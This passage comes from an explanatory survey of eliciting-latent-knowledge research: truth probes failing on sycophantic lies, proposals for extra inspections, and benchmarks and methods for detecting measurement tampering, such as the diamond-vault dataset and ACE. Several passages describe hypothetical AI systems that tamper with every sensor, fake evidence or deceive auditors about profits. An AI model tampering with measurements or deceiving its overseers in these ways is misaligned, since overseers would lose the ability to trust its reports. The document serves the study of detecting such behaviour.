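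*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found clear limits when it tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and probes for five types of truth worked well on one another's data. But these five types of probe failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lying scored only about 0.28 on the five types. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and the five types in base models than in chat models, which suggests that post-training is partly responsible for the failure.

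*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes generalize much worse when judging a statement takes even a few steps of computation. This is a bad sign for ELK, where the probe has to generalize from cases people can follow to cases they can't. These results don't rule out a truth direction that works everywhere, but training a probe on labels from easy cases doesn't reliably find one.

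### Asking for more inspections

Some test would usually reveal tampering, so another approach is to ask for the probabilities of many more tests. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers several ways to do this and how each could fail.

One approach is to install extra sensors and show their readings to the people who label the data, without training the predictor on those readings. But a human simulator could still learn to predict the readings, and then answer as a person who had seen all of them would.

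A more ambitious proposal trains the model to predict the reading of any sensor from a description of it. People could then ask about hundreds of inspections that nobody has carried out, which comes close to reading out the full predictive state. However, every sensor described in the training data existed. If the model can tell that a new one doesn't, it may treat the description only as evidence that someone typed something strange into the data, instead of predicting what the sensor would read if someone had installed it. This is similar to the model that treated its own prescription as evidence about the patient.

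Even a correct prediction of what a hypothetical sensor would show may not reveal what happened. If the AI system tampers with every sensor it finds, it would have tampered with that one too, so a correct prediction would match the sensor's false reading.

People also have to think of the right inspection. If the thief left a good replica instead of a photograph, only a jeweller's test would reveal the theft. Someone who hadn't considered a replica might never ask for that test, even though the model could predict its result. The Alignment Research Center imagines an extreme case in which tiny machines replace everything in the room and imitate the result of almost any experiment, down to the sound of a cracking egg. If the imitation were perfect, the vault would be like the process with two copies of SR, and only the history, including the building of the machines, would distinguish the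 real diamond from the fake.

Another proposal is to look for a short series of later actions that would expose the tampering. However, an AI system could also produce alarming evidence in a room where nothing is wrong, so the test has to compare how many steps each takes. Suppose any tampering from scratch takes at least 100 steps, and tampering that took 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. Tampering that took 200 steps can be exposed in 10, far fewer than it takes to fake a problem. But tampering that took 2,100 steps takes 200 to undo, so a room altered this thoroughly would look safer than an untouched one.

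These failures are possible, but the Alignment Research Center doesn't estimate how likely they are. Asking for more tests would often expose simple tampering, as a second camera would expose the photograph.

### Detecting tampering in experiments

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a measurable version of the vault as one of the four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example is a short Python program in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements then check for the diamond by its shine, hardness and name. Some programs remove the diamond but rewrite the measurement code so that all three results are still positive.

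The training data include a trusted set, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, in which they may not be. The task is to tell real positives from fake ones without labels for the fake ones. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the project, calls this a specific case of ELK, and probably the most important and tractable kind.

The method that did best on the vault and on two of the other datasets uses examples of failed tampering to detect tampering that succeeded. If the measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with them. So the researchers train a probe on a model's activations to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, and then apply it to examples in which every measurement is positive. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later replicated this method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective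 Disagreement*. They report an AUROC of 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on a dataset of stories about an AI system that may deceive its auditors about its profits. The original scores were 0.95 and 0.86, and Daniels and colleagues suspect that small random variations in training explain the difference.

These are good results for a method that uses no labels for the hidden fact, but the models had only about 350 million and one billion parameters. On the most realistic dataset, where the task is to tell whether a function that passes its tests is actually correct, Roger and colleagues found no method that performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the right answers. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, the same kind of reversal that Jayabahu found.

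The method also depends on the AI system sometimes missing a measurement when it tampers with them, which a more capable system might never do. Daniels and colleagues therefore tested ACE, a method that ignores the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers to match the labels on trusted data while disagreeing confidently on some of the unlabelled examples. Ideally, one learns to recognize the diamond and the other learns to predict the measurements.

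Deciding which classifier is which usually requires a few labelled hard cases, but the structure of this problem makes them unnecessary. Tampering makes the measurements positive when the diamond is gone, so the classifier for the diamond should be the one that outputs "no" when the classifiers disagree. ACE came within 0.01 of the best AUROC on the vault and clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories. But Daniels and colleagues warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

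Another approach looks for unusual processing instead of the hidden fact. If a model normally predicts a diamond on camera because the diamond is there, a prediction it makes for another reason may produce different activations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models that answered correctly for some names and used a faulty rule for others. They gave their detectors trusted examples from the easiest quarter of questions, then tested the detectors on the hardest quarter.

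The best detector, which also used unlabelled test examples, had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral it did nearly as well when the faulty rule gave the right answer (0.926) as when it didn't (0.964). It therefore detected how the model reached its answer, not just whether the answer was wrong, which is what detecting tampering requires. But no detector worked on every model and task. Using a wider range of names also made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests detectors in the original setup were partly recognizing the names.
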